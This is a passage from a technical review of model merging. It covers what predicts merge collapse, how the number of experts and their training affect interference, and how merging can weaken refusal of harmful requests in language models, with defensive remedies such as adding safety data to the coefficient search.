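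Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks rather than the method. They found highly significant differences between tasks (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE) but no significant differences between methods (p = 0.58). The conclusion about tasks is well supported, but the one about methods is weaker because three of the five methods were nearly the same operation. Merging with task vectors, as they describe it, adds the average of the vectors to the base model, which is the same as averaging the experts, and SLERP is close to averaging when the models are similar. These three methods lost 17.0% to 17.6% on average for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 26.1% for TIES and 62.6% for DARE. The test also compared methods without accounting for the task, so large differences between tasks could hide a difference between methods.

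Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5-3B experts to find out which properties predict collapse. For each pair, they computed four measures of parameter conflict: the share of opposite signs, the relative difference between the updates, the part of that difference due to opposite signs, and the cosine similarity of the task vectors. None correlated significantly with the merging loss for any merging method. The distance between the experts' last-layer hidden states, measured on five examples from each task, correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

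The reported results give only p-values, which exaggerate the contrast between representation distance and the parameter measures. If each pair counts as one observation, the significant p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, and the lowest p-value for a parameter measure, 0.085, corresponds to about 0.33. Representation distance was the better predictor, but 28 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of parameter conflict.

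For larger merges, Cao and colleagues convert the distances to similarities between 0 and 1. An expert's merging difficulty score is the reciprocal of its average similarity to the others. Among the eight Qwen2.5-3B experts, the two tasks that averaging damaged most had the highest scores, 4.89 for WNLI and 2.51 for QQP. The rest scored between 1.47 and 1.78. The score was less reliable for the LoRA adapters. In one group, the worst-affected task had the highest score, 8.15, and lost 68% to 79%. But two other tasks in the group lost between 30% and 58% despite scores of only 1.62 and 1.94, while a task with a score of 2.78 never lost more than 17%.

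### The bound on representation distance

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why distance matters. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two experts' hidden states, averaged over inputs, and let d be the number of values in a hidden state. The distortion of a merge is its squared distance from the expert it matches worst. The paper's introduction states that no weighted average of the experts can have a distortion below

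Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

This formula cannot give the minimum distortion in general. A merge halfway between two experts is Δ/2 from each, so its distortion is Δ²/4. The formula gives that value only when d = 1. It gives Δ²/3 when d = 2 and almost Δ²/2 for a language model, whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

The formula is an upper limit on the distortion of the best merge, reached only in the worst arrangement of experts. It comes from Jung's theorem of 1901, which limits the size of the smallest ball that can enclose points no more than Δ apart. The ball is largest when the points are all equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, whose centre is Δ/√3 from each corner. The actual lower limit in the proof is Δ²/4, because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of two points that are Δ apart.

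Knowing the number of experts, n, tightens the upper limit. Because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions, the best weighted average has a distortion of at most Δ² × (n − 1)/(2n). For eight experts, the minimum distortion is between 0.25Δ² and about 0.44Δ². A plain average can have a higher distortion. If seven experts have identical hidden states and the eighth is Δ away, the average is ⅞Δ from the eighth, so the distortion is about 0.77Δ². This resembles the WNLI result, in which one expert was unlike the rest and lost most of its skill while several others lost little.

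The upper limit also depends on a doubtful assumption by Cao and colleagues, that every weighted average of the experts has the same low training loss. They infer from this that hidden states change linearly with the weights, which does not follow because networks with equal losses can compute quite different things. If the assumption held for every expert's task, averaging could not cause collapse on the training data. The lower limit does not depend on this assumption. The theorem gives a reason to measure representation distance, but it does not predict which merges will fail, because neither limit shows how much a given distortion reduces accuracy.

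### How far the method matters

Zhou and colleagues tested more measures on more pairs, but with image classifiers rather than language models. They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on each of 20 tasks and merged all 190 pairs of fine-tuned models from each version using five methods. For each pair they computed 28 measures, based on activations, gradients, the geometry of the task vectors and the overlap of the task vectors' main directions. A gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in a model's weights or inputs. They fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict the merged models' accuracy, then tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

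The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the version of CLIP, so even the best predictions accounted for only about half of the variation between pairs. The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the two experts' gradients. Leaving out the gradient measures reduced the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for the geometry of the task vectors. The other leading predictors depended on the merging method, with one set shared by averaging, DARE and TSV-Merge and another by task arithmetic and TIES.

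*Will it Merge?* (2026) attributes success more to the individual expert. In its experiments, experts that merged well with some partners also merged well with others, and the base model's prior knowledge was a key predictor of which experts merged well. Zhou and colleagues object that this work covered only LoRA adapters and relied mainly on one merging method. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an expert such as WNLI's can merge poorly with every other expert in its group while the choice of method still affects how much is lost.

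### Erasing the interaction between updates

Interference could also arise inside the merged network, as an interaction between updates that none of the experts shows alone. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, isolated this interaction by running the same prompt through four models: the base model, the base model with task vector A, the base model with task vector B, and the base model with both. If h is the hidden state at a given layer, the cross-term is

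I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

Suppose one hidden value is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 with A and 1.3 with B. If the two effects were additive, the merged model's value would be 1.7. If it is actually 1.9, the cross-term is 0.2.

Zhu subtracted the cross-term from the merged model's hidden state partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run. In merges of two LoRA experts based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the later layers recreated almost all of a cross-term erased early, but erasing it near the output brought the model's predictions closer to what simple addition would give. These merges already performed well, so the experiment could not show whether erasing the cross-term repairs a failed merge.

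For that test, Zhu merged six experts with a merging coefficient of 1.5. The code expert scored about 0.9 on code, but the merged models scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three training runs. Removing the whole cross-term at the last layer tested left all three scores unchanged, and no erasure in the later layers reached the 25% recovery that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a repair. Zhu also held the hidden states for every token of the prompt and answer at the values predicted by simple addition, and the model still scored only 0.25 to 0.39. The merge would therefore have failed even without any interaction between the updates.

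The result was similar in a separate test that merged three experts based on Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 2, where erasure recovered at most 4% of the loss. But reducing the coefficient did help. In the run with the greatest damage, lowering it from 2 to 1.5 cut the average loss on code across four merging methods from 30.2% to 14.7%, and lowering it to 1 cut the loss to 10.5%. Zhu concludes that the combined updates themselves cause the collapse and that the cross-term merely accompanies it.

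Erasing the cross-term at an earlier layer recovered about 30% of the lost code score in two of the three smaller runs but made the third much worse. Removing only a quarter of it at every token raised the code score in all three, but also made the model worse at predicting the experts' answers. Removing the full cross-term is therefore not a reliable repair, though removing part of it might still help.

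Zhu also tested whether measures of interference could identify the best merging method. One measure is how far the merged model's output is from what simple addition predicts, relative to the experts' separate effects. Another is the distance between the merged model's hidden states and the experts' hidden states. The table gives the results for the failed merge of six experts, including those for a method that only trims small changes.

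| Method | Code score | Interaction in the output | Hidden-state distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

A developer who chose the merge with the least interaction would have picked task arithmetic, which scored half as much as TIES. Hidden-state distance ranked all four methods correctly, and did so again in the most damaged 7-billion-parameter merge. The output measure also depended heavily on prompt wording. For two-expert merges, putting the same coding prompts inside an instruction template reduced the measure about twentyfold, mainly because the template greatly increased the experts' separate effects.

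These results support Cao and colleagues' emphasis on representations, but the two distances have different uses. Cao and colleagues compare the experts with one another, which can be done before merging. Zhu compares the experts with the merged model, which can help a developer choose between finished merges but can't be used to predict a failure before merging.

### The size of the updates

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict a failed merge from the weights alone. They define interference at each parameter as the variance of the experts' updates, which equals the mean of the squared updates minus the square of their mean. In the four-parameter example, this is 0.0625 for the first parameter, where the signs conflict, and 0.0600 for the fourth, where the signs agree but only one expert made a large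 change. The measure therefore counts both opposite signs and unequal sizes as interference.

Their score for a merge of n experts is

c × √(I/n)

where I is the average variance and c is a multiplier applied to the average task vector. They first shrink each task vector to the length of the shortest. They tested the score on 22 merges from four model families, comparing each merged model with its base model on six general tests. Seven merges were destructive, meaning that they scored more than 10 points below the base model or had very poor perplexity. The other 15 scored no more than a point below the base model.

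A threshold of 0.0019 identified five of the seven destructive merges with no false positives. Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold, predicted 14 outcomes in advance, and got 12 right. The evidence is less independent than it seems, because four of the five merges above the threshold included a Qwen2.5 coding expert.

Sign conflict was a misleading predictor of merge failure. The largest share of variance from opposing signs, 72%, occurred in a merge of eight experts that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. That merge scored within 0.1 points of the base model, while a destructive merge of Qwen2.5-7B's Coder and Coder-Instruct models had a share of only 1.3%. The overall size of the updates separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as the variance score did, so the variance score may work mainly by detecting large updates rather than disagreement between them.

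The merge of Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and coding experts shows the effect of task-vector size. Each expert alone solved more than 80% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, but their merge solved only 22%. A clash between their specialities does not readily explain the loss of a skill that both experts had. When a third expert, an instruction-following model, was added, the merge did no damage. The share of variance from opposing signs rose from 29% to 44%, but the interference score fell about a hundredfold, probably because the new expert's task vector was much shorter and the rescaling step shrank the other two to match.

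Shrinking the updates directly also prevented the collapse. The average of the mathematics and coding experts scored 49.5 on the six tests, against 68.0 for the base model. Scaling this average down uniformly to 2.2% of its original length raised the score to 68.1. Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, reduces the average to the same length but concentrates what remains in the largest entries. It scored 67.8 and did slightly better than the base model on coding tests. However, it did not keep the mathematics expert's skill, solving only 30.2% of the problems on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, compared with the expert's 53.6%.

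In the usual account of interference, averaging makes useful changes too small. Opposite signs and near-zero entries both contribute, and a larger merging coefficient can compensate. In the collapses that Zhu and Lee and colleagues studied, the combined changes were instead too large, and a smaller coefficient helped. Cao and colleagues' merging loss covers both problems because it compares the merged model with each expert. Lee and colleagues compare the merged model with the base model, so a merge can score as harmless on their measure even if it has lost everything the experts learned.

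Size does not explain every collapse either. Lee and colleagues' threshold missed two destructive merges, whose performance fell about 30 points below the base model. One combined Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics expert with a finance expert and scored 0.00065, higher than every harmless merge, so a lower threshold would have caught it. The other combined Coder with Coder-Instruct and scored 0.00019, within the harmless range. Little of the variance in either merge came from opposing signs, so counting sign conflicts would not have predicted these failures.

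## How the number of experts and their training affect interference

How much experts interfere with each other depends partly on choices developers make before merging, such as how many experts to combine and how to train them.

### The number of experts

Each expert added to an average reduces the share of the others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that this puts a ceiling on merging. They assume that the experts are LoRA adapters and treat the entries of each task vector as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. They also assume that every task vector has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of n task vectors then has the variance

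σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.60 for two experts, 0.40 for four, 0.33 for six and 0.28 for ten, and it never falls below 0.20. Wang and colleagues treat the falling variance as the benefit of merging, so they conclude that the benefit runs out.

The formula follows from the assumptions, but this reading is doubtful. Lower variance is an advantage when averaging noisy measurements of one quantity, but in a task vector, variance reflects the size of the changes, so falling variance means the merged model is moving back towards the base model. If the experts are uncorrelated, the average of ten task vectors has a tenth of the variance and about a third of the length of a single one. A larger merging coefficient can offset this reduction in length.

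Wang and colleagues' other main argument uses Gaussian width, which measures how far a set of points extends in a typical direction. Draw a random direction g with normally distributed entries, find the two points in the set S that lie furthest apart along it, and halve the result. The Gaussian width is the average over all such draws:

w(S) = ½ E[max g · (x − y)], for x and y in S

A line segment of length 2 has a width of about 0.8 in a space of any dimension, while a ball of radius 1 in a thousand dimensions has a width of about 32 because it extends in every direction.

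The set in question contains all the weights whose loss is within ε of the merged model's. If each of M experts opens one more dimension of this set, its width is about

√(2ε(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_M))

where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i. With equal curvatures, the width doubles from one expert to four and doubles again only at sixteen. Growth slows but never stops, so the formula does not single out six experts or any other number. Nor does it guarantee that every gain is smaller than the last. Wang and colleagues expect later experts to add directions with low curvature, where 1/λ is large, and such directions could add more width than earlier ones.

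The figure of about six comes from experiments with two methods that search for good merges. GENOME evolves a population of models by combining their weights, making random changes and keeping the best performers. Model Swarms moves a group of models through weight space towards the best weights found so far. Wang and colleagues gave each method two to ten experts based on Gemma-2-2B-it and ran every test five times. The methods' average scores across six benchmarks were as follows.

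| Experts | GENOME | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| 10 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

GENOME scored highest with six experts and Model Swarms with four, but the differences beyond four are small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the gain from two to four came from two benchmarks, MATH and CommonsenseQA. The third or fourth expert may have had useful skills that the later ones did not add to. The benchmarks also don't test each expert's speciality, so the plateau shows that additional experts stopped helping but does not show that they erased what earlier ones had learned.

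Such losses become visible when every expert has its own test. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, merged 8, 14 and 20 image classifiers based on a small version of CLIP. The experts' own accuracy averaged between 91% and 93% in each group, but the accuracy of the models merged with task arithmetic fell from 71.1% with 8 experts to 65.4% with 14 and 61.3% with 20. With a larger version of CLIP, task arithmetic fell from 84.8% to 74.0%, while Iso-CTS, an extension of Iso-C, fell only from 94.9% to 90.2%. The decline was gradual, and its size depended on the model and the merging method.

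### The length of training

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that better experts can make worse merges. Developers usually assume the opposite and train each expert until it stops improving. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on eight image classification tasks and the language model T5-Base on seven language tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged experts that had trained for the same number of steps.

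| | Vision, 256 steps | Vision, 2,048 steps | Language, 256 steps | Language, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on their own tasks | 88.4% | 90.0% | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7% | 69.8% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| TIES | 75.8% | 73.8% | 75.7% | 72.2% |

Long training did not hurt plain averaging, perhaps because averaging shrinks every update and longer training offsets this by making the updates larger. But its best scores, 65.9% in vision and 65.2% in language, were well below those of the other methods. LoRA experts were more sensitive to long training. In vision, the scores of TIES merges of adapters fell from 66.9% at 128 steps to 50.7% at 2,048, even though the experts themselves improved by about a point. The drop was smaller for adapters with a higher rank.

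Horoi and colleagues blame the memorisation of hard examples. Early in training, they scored each image by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct label. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss and so dominated further training. The researchers then trained 40 models on each dataset, leaving out a different selection of images each time, and defined an image's memorisation score as

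(average confidence in the correct label after training with the image) − (average confidence after training without it)

For hard images, this rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048. It stayed near 0.05 for medium-difficulty images and never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Merging undid much of this late learning. More than half of the training images that the experts classified correctly but the merged models did not were among the hardest 30%. Sign conflicts, overlap and the variance between task vectors also increased with training.

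This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. Models tend to classify hard images by narrow margins, so almost any damage to the weights would affect those images first. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training, the merged models performed worse, so models also learn something from hard examples that remains after merging.

More generally, long training is likely to make merging harder because the experts start from the same weights and then move apart. After one step of ordinary gradient descent from the base model, the task vectors add up to exactly one step of joint training, because all the gradients are computed at the same weights. In later steps, the experts compute their gradients at different weights from one another, so the sum matches joint training less closely. This also supports training in short rounds and merging after each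 one.

Stopping training early improved the merged model. In one test, Horoi and colleagues checked each T5 expert's validation accuracy every 100 steps and stopped training after five checks in a row without improvement. Training took 485 steps on average but varied widely between tasks. The experts reached 82.3%, about the same as with 2,048 steps, while their TIES merge reached 76.9% instead of 72.2%. Developers can stop early without consulting one another, or they can publish an intermediate checkpoint alongside the finished expert.

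The same advice may not suit newer models. Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES merges of Qwen 3.5 adapters worked best when the experts had trained for 1.5 to 5 times as long as they needed to reach their lowest validation loss, although plain averages got worse with the extra training. Their adapters had twice the rank of those used by Horoi and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

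### Supervised and reinforcement-trained experts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, used both methods to train Llama-3.1-8B experts for five tasks with automatically checkable answers. For reinforcement learning, they mainly used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. They then merged the experts in pairs. Each TIES score in the table is an average over the expert's merges with the others.

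| Task | Supervised expert | After TIES | Reinforcement-trained expert | After TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
| Average | 65.1 | 49.9 | 72.2 | 67.1 |

Merging lowered the supervised experts' average score by 23% and the reinforcement-trained experts' by 7%. (Ren and colleagues report a 19% loss for the supervised experts, but the expert average they used does not match the individual scores.) With plain averaging, the losses were closer, at 26% and 17%. The reinforcement-trained experts also lost less with two other algorithms and with base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters, and the gap widened as more experts were merged.

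The reinforcement-trained experts had fewer sign conflicts at every level of trimming, especially among the largest updates. Ren and colleagues also measured the strength of the conflicts with a conflict norm. They multiplied the two experts' changes to each parameter, then took the length of the vector formed by the negative products. In the four-parameter example, only the first parameter has opposite signs, so the conflict norm is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Halving both task vectors reduces it to 0.01 without changing any sign. The conflict norm grew more slowly during reinforcement learning, but much of that difference may be due to the size of the updates rather than their agreement.

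Task vectors were much longer after supervised training than after reinforcement learning, at 6.50 against 0.78 for mathematics and 7.75 against 0.71 for coding. Direction also mattered, since moving a supervised expert towards its merge partner lowered its performance, while moving it the same distance in a random direction had little effect.

Ren and colleagues attribute the shorter updates partly to the training data. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them requires smaller changes. Supervised training on good answers sampled from the model itself produced a mathematics task vector with an intermediate length of 2.36.

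Reinforcement learning also makes smaller updates as the model succeeds more often, because it multiplies each update by the answer's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average size of the advantage is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time, but only 0.04 for one that is right 98% of the time. GRPO weakens this effect by dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average falls only from 1 to 0.28. Learning from failures seems to help too. When Ren and colleagues ignored answers with negative advantages, the experts' average score on three tasks fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and merging reduced their performance more.

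However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the kind of training. Reinforcement learning used a fifth of the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning, which would tend to make the updates smaller anyway. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following before reinforcement learning began, so the experts shared a basic grounding in these skills and merging mainly put at risk what reinforcement learning had added. This preparation did not include logic puzzles, but the reinforcement-trained experts still lost less on them (24% to 56%, depending on the merging method) than the supervised experts did (48% to 65%).

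### Preparing experts to be merged

Developers can also design the training itself to make experts more compatible. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, propose subspace tuning, which restricts fine-tuning to directions that matter little in the base model. The method applies the decomposition behind singular-vector merging to each weight matrix W, where each pattern links one input direction to one output direction. It puts the k strongest output directions in the columns of a matrix U and the corresponding input directions in V. It then replaces every training update ΔW with

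(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The factor on the right prevents changes in how the layer responds to protected inputs, and the one on the left prevents changes to protected outputs. If W is a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with the entries 3 and 1, and k = 1, only the entry of 1 can change. Chavan and colleagues protect 99% of the directions. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, or 41 × 41 = 1,681 adjustable values instead of about 16.8 million.

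Qwen3-8B could still learn under this constraint. The table compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with subspace tuning, giving each expert's score on its own task and, in brackets, the change in its average score on five general tests.

| Task | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Subspace tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 (−25.5) | 80.1 (−1.0) |
| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 (−57.3) | 73.0 (+1.3) |
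| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 (−44.7) | 72.4 (−2.1) |

Chavan and colleagues also merged experts for these three tasks by adding their full task vectors to the base model. Merged pairs of subspace-tuned experts scored close to the separate experts, and merging all three lost much less performance than merging the ordinary experts. The researchers did not tune the merging coefficient, though, and a smaller one might have helped the ordinary experts. In the version of subspace tuning shown in the table, the finance expert had gained little over the base model and the medical expert nothing, so these two would have had little new skill to lose in a merge.

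Subspace tuning protects the base model's abilities from each expert, but it does not keep the experts' updates apart, because experts with the same base model also have the same few free directions. The method requires little coordination between developers. They must adopt it before training, but each can work out the protected directions from the base model without seeing anyone else's data or weights. An optional refresh recalculates these directions from the expert's current weights every 10 or 100 steps. This usually helps the expert learn, but the protected directions may then differ between experts.

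Ramesh and colleagues' method, Resolving Interference, works on experts that already exist. It trains each expert a little further before merging, with two aims: to preserve its predictions on its own task and to return its predictions on the other tasks to those of the base model. The loss is

D(original expert, adapted expert) on its own task + λ × D(base model, adapted expert) on the other tasks

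where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. Here λ sets the balance between the two aims, and the researchers used λ = 1. A mathematics expert should thus keep its skill in mathematics but behave like the base model when it receives a coding request.

An expert that reads house numbers in photographs was 97.6% accurate on its own. Adding the full task vectors of seven other image experts lowered its accuracy to 41.0%, but adding the adapted versions lowered it only to 94.9%. The improvement was smaller for five language experts based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 66.5 on their own tasks. Adaptation raised the merged model's average from 65.1 to 66.9 with task arithmetic and from 64.7 to 67.6 with TIES. The largest gain with TIES was in instruction following, where the score rose from 44.4 to 54.6, compared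 with 60.8 for the expert. When 20 image experts were combined with TSV-Merge, adaptation raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.1%.

The main experiments adapted the experts on unlabelled inputs from the test sets, which could have inflated the scores. But in a check with eight image experts, inputs from the training sets worked just as well, giving 89.0% accuracy compared with 88.7% for test inputs and 85.4% without adaptation. Unrelated photographs from ImageNet gave 87.0%.

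Resolving Interference requires more cooperation than subspace tuning. Developers need sample inputs from one another's tasks, but not one another's experts, because the base model provides the target for those tasks. In the language experiments, including answers written by the experts usually improved the results further. Companies may be unable to share such text if it comes from private deployments. The method also makes merging less convenient, since each language expert needed 500 additional training steps. If developers add an expert later, the earlier ones will not have adapted to its task and may need further training.

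## How merging weakens refusal

A merged model can refuse fewer harmful requests than the models that went into it, for three reasons. An expert that has already lost its refusals may pass the loss on to the merged model. An update that taught refusal may shrink when a developer averages it with several unrelated updates. Or a developer may choose the merging coefficients by testing only skills, so the search does not penalize coefficients that remove refusals. All three can occur in one merge. A developer can address the first by leaving out the unsafe expert, the second by giving the safety update more weight, and the third by adding a safety test to the search for coefficients.

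### Inheriting an expert's weakness

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how merging affects safety. The researchers used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are chat models with safety training, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other three are experts: MAmmoTH-2 in science and mathematics, WizardMath in mathematics, and OpenBioLLM in biology and medicine. The researchers gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails30K dataset and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label the replies as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of replies labelled safe, which includes harmless answers as well as refusals.

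Before merging, the experts were much less safe than the chat models. Mistral gave safe answers to 91.5% of the prompts and Llama 3 to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for MAmmoTH and 48.3% for OpenBioLLM. The researchers merged Mistral with MAmmoTH and Llama 3 with OpenBioLLM, trying a fixed grid of coefficients and reporting the merge with the best accuracy in the expert's field. Depending on the merging method, the Mistral merges scored between 72.7% and 75.1%, and the Llama merges between 82.3% and 89.3%. Every merge scored between its two parents, but the Mistral merges fell slightly below the midpoint and the Llama merges well above it, so an unsafe expert does not reduce safety by a fixed amount.

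The choice of base model may explain part of the loss. Hammoud and colleagues treat this choice as arbitrary and use the chat model. Suppose that the expert's developers actually started from the purely pre-trained model, θ_pre. Write c for the changes that turned θ_pre into the chat model, including its safety training, and s for the changes that taught the expert its skill. The expert's task vector relative to the chat model is then s − c, and adding it with a merging coefficient λ gives

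θ_pre + (1 − λ)c + λs

Adding the expert's skill therefore removes the same fraction of the chat model's safety training. With two such experts, the factor on c becomes 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. If both coefficients are 0.6, the factor is −0.2, and the merge subtracts safety training from the pre-trained model. Such a merge could be less safe than any of its parents. (The formula holds for task arithmetic and only roughly for methods such as TIES.)

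Merges this unsafe are in public use. In June 2024, Hammoud and colleagues tested mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a public model made by merging seven models with DARE, which users had downloaded more than 3,000 times. The seven parents answered between 61.8% and 93.0% of the prompts safely, with a mean of 77.5%, while the merged model answered only 53.0% safely. Broken output probably didn't cause the drop, because a classifier would tend to label gibberish as safe.

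### Choosing coefficients by accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues found an even larger drop when they merged three models and let an evolutionary algorithm, EvoMM, choose the coefficients. In each round, EvoMM draws several sets of coefficients at random, builds a merged model from each, scores the models, and draws the next sets close to the best one. The parents, Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH, gave safe answers to 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of the prompts. When the researchers scored the merged models only on questions from the expert models' fields, the final TIES merge gave safe answers to 49.1% of the prompts and the DARE-TIES merge to 48.3%, both well below MAmmoTH, the least safe parent.

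Inheritance alone cannot explain this, because a grid search using the same three models and TIES method produced a merge that scored 76.5%. The two merges differed only in their coefficients and in how much of each task vector they kept. EvoMM's TIES merge was also less accurate than the grid-search merge, so it did not gain skill in exchange for safety. It scored 56.2% against 59.2% on ARC, a science test, and 73.2% against 74.8% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

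Part of the problem was that the expert models had generated both the questions that guided the search and their answers. Using questions from real benchmarks instead raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7% in the merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, and accuracy from 73.2% to 73.8%. Better data on skills recovered much of the lost safety, but only by chance, because the search still did not measure refusal.

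### Adding safety data to the search

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat safety as one more task when choosing coefficients. It requires two sets of 1,000 questions with answers. For the safety set, a language model without safety training writes harmful questions, and all the parents answer them. Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals, and the researchers keep one refusal per question at random, discarding any question that no parent refused. For the other set, each expert writes and answers questions in its own field. EvoMM then looks for the merge with the lowest value of

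L_safety + αL_expert

where each term is the merged model's average loss on the stored answers, and α, which the researchers set to 0.3, controls the weight given to skills. The search changes only the coefficients and settings such as the share of each task vector to keep. It can therefore find a safer mixture of the parents, but it cannot teach the merged model to refuse.

The researchers also added the safety set to LM-Cocktail, a quicker method that needs no search. It measures each model's average loss ℓ on the data and averages the models' weights, giving model i the fraction

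e^(−ℓᵢ) / (e^(−ℓ₁) + e^(−ℓ₂) + … + e^(−ℓₙ))

Suppose an expert model has a loss of 1.0 on questions in its field and a chat model has a loss of 1.5, which gives the expert 62% of the weight. If we add an equally large safety set, on which the expert's loss is 2.5 and the chat model's is 0.5, their average losses become 1.75 and 1.0, and the expert's share falls to 32%.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers with each way of choosing the coefficients. The last two columns are both EvoMM searches.

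| Models merged | Method | Grid search | Skill data only | Skill and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
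| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

Adding safety data made merges safer in every EvoMM comparison, by 5 to 33 points, and improved the safety of the LM-Cocktail merges by 1.5 to 3 points, with almost no loss of skill. The two-model LM-Cocktail merges lost 0.1 points of accuracy, while the two-model EvoMM merges were at least as accurate as with skill data alone and stayed within a point of the grid search. However, the safety improvement over the grid search was much smaller, at most 8.4 points and only 0.1 for the three-model TIES merge, so the safety data mainly undid damage that the search on skills had caused. No merge was as safe as its safest parent, and those containing Mistral stayed at least 10 points below it.

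The method requires little data or computation. Two hundred questions in each set worked nearly as well as a thousand, and one search took about 45 minutes on four A100 processors. The balance between the two losses matters more than the number of questions. In the TIES merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, raising α from 0.3 to 1 cut the share of safe answers from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving accuracy.

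Hammoud and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Their safety set pairs harmful questions with refusals but contains no harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, so the search could favour a model that refuses too readily. The multiple-choice skill tests would not reveal this. The method also relies on at least one parent model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

### Diluting a safety update

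Refusal can also weaken when every expert is sound. If a developer averages a safety expert with four others, the safety update is left at a fifth of its original strength. The effect on refusal depends on the network, but a simple model gives a rough idea. It assumes that the log-odds of refusing a harmful request (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying) change in proportion to the strength of each update. Suppose the base model has log-odds of −2, so it refuses 12% of the time, and the full safety update adds 4, which raises refusal to 88%. At one-fifth strength, the update adds only 0.8, and refusal is 23%. If each of the other four updates would lower the log-odds by 0.5 at full strength, together they subtract another 0.4 after averaging, and refusal falls to 17%.

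Kozodoi and colleagues measured refusal in merges of this kind. They used five Qwen 3.5 experts, including one for safety, at sizes of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The experts' five domains come from *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard test of merging that scores safety by how often the model refuses to answer. Kozodoi and colleagues saved every expert at eight points in training, from a quarter to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss, and merged the five experts at each point. The table gives each method's highest refusal rate on HarmBench across the eight training lengths.

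| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Greedy soup | 9.0% | 12.5% | 23.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
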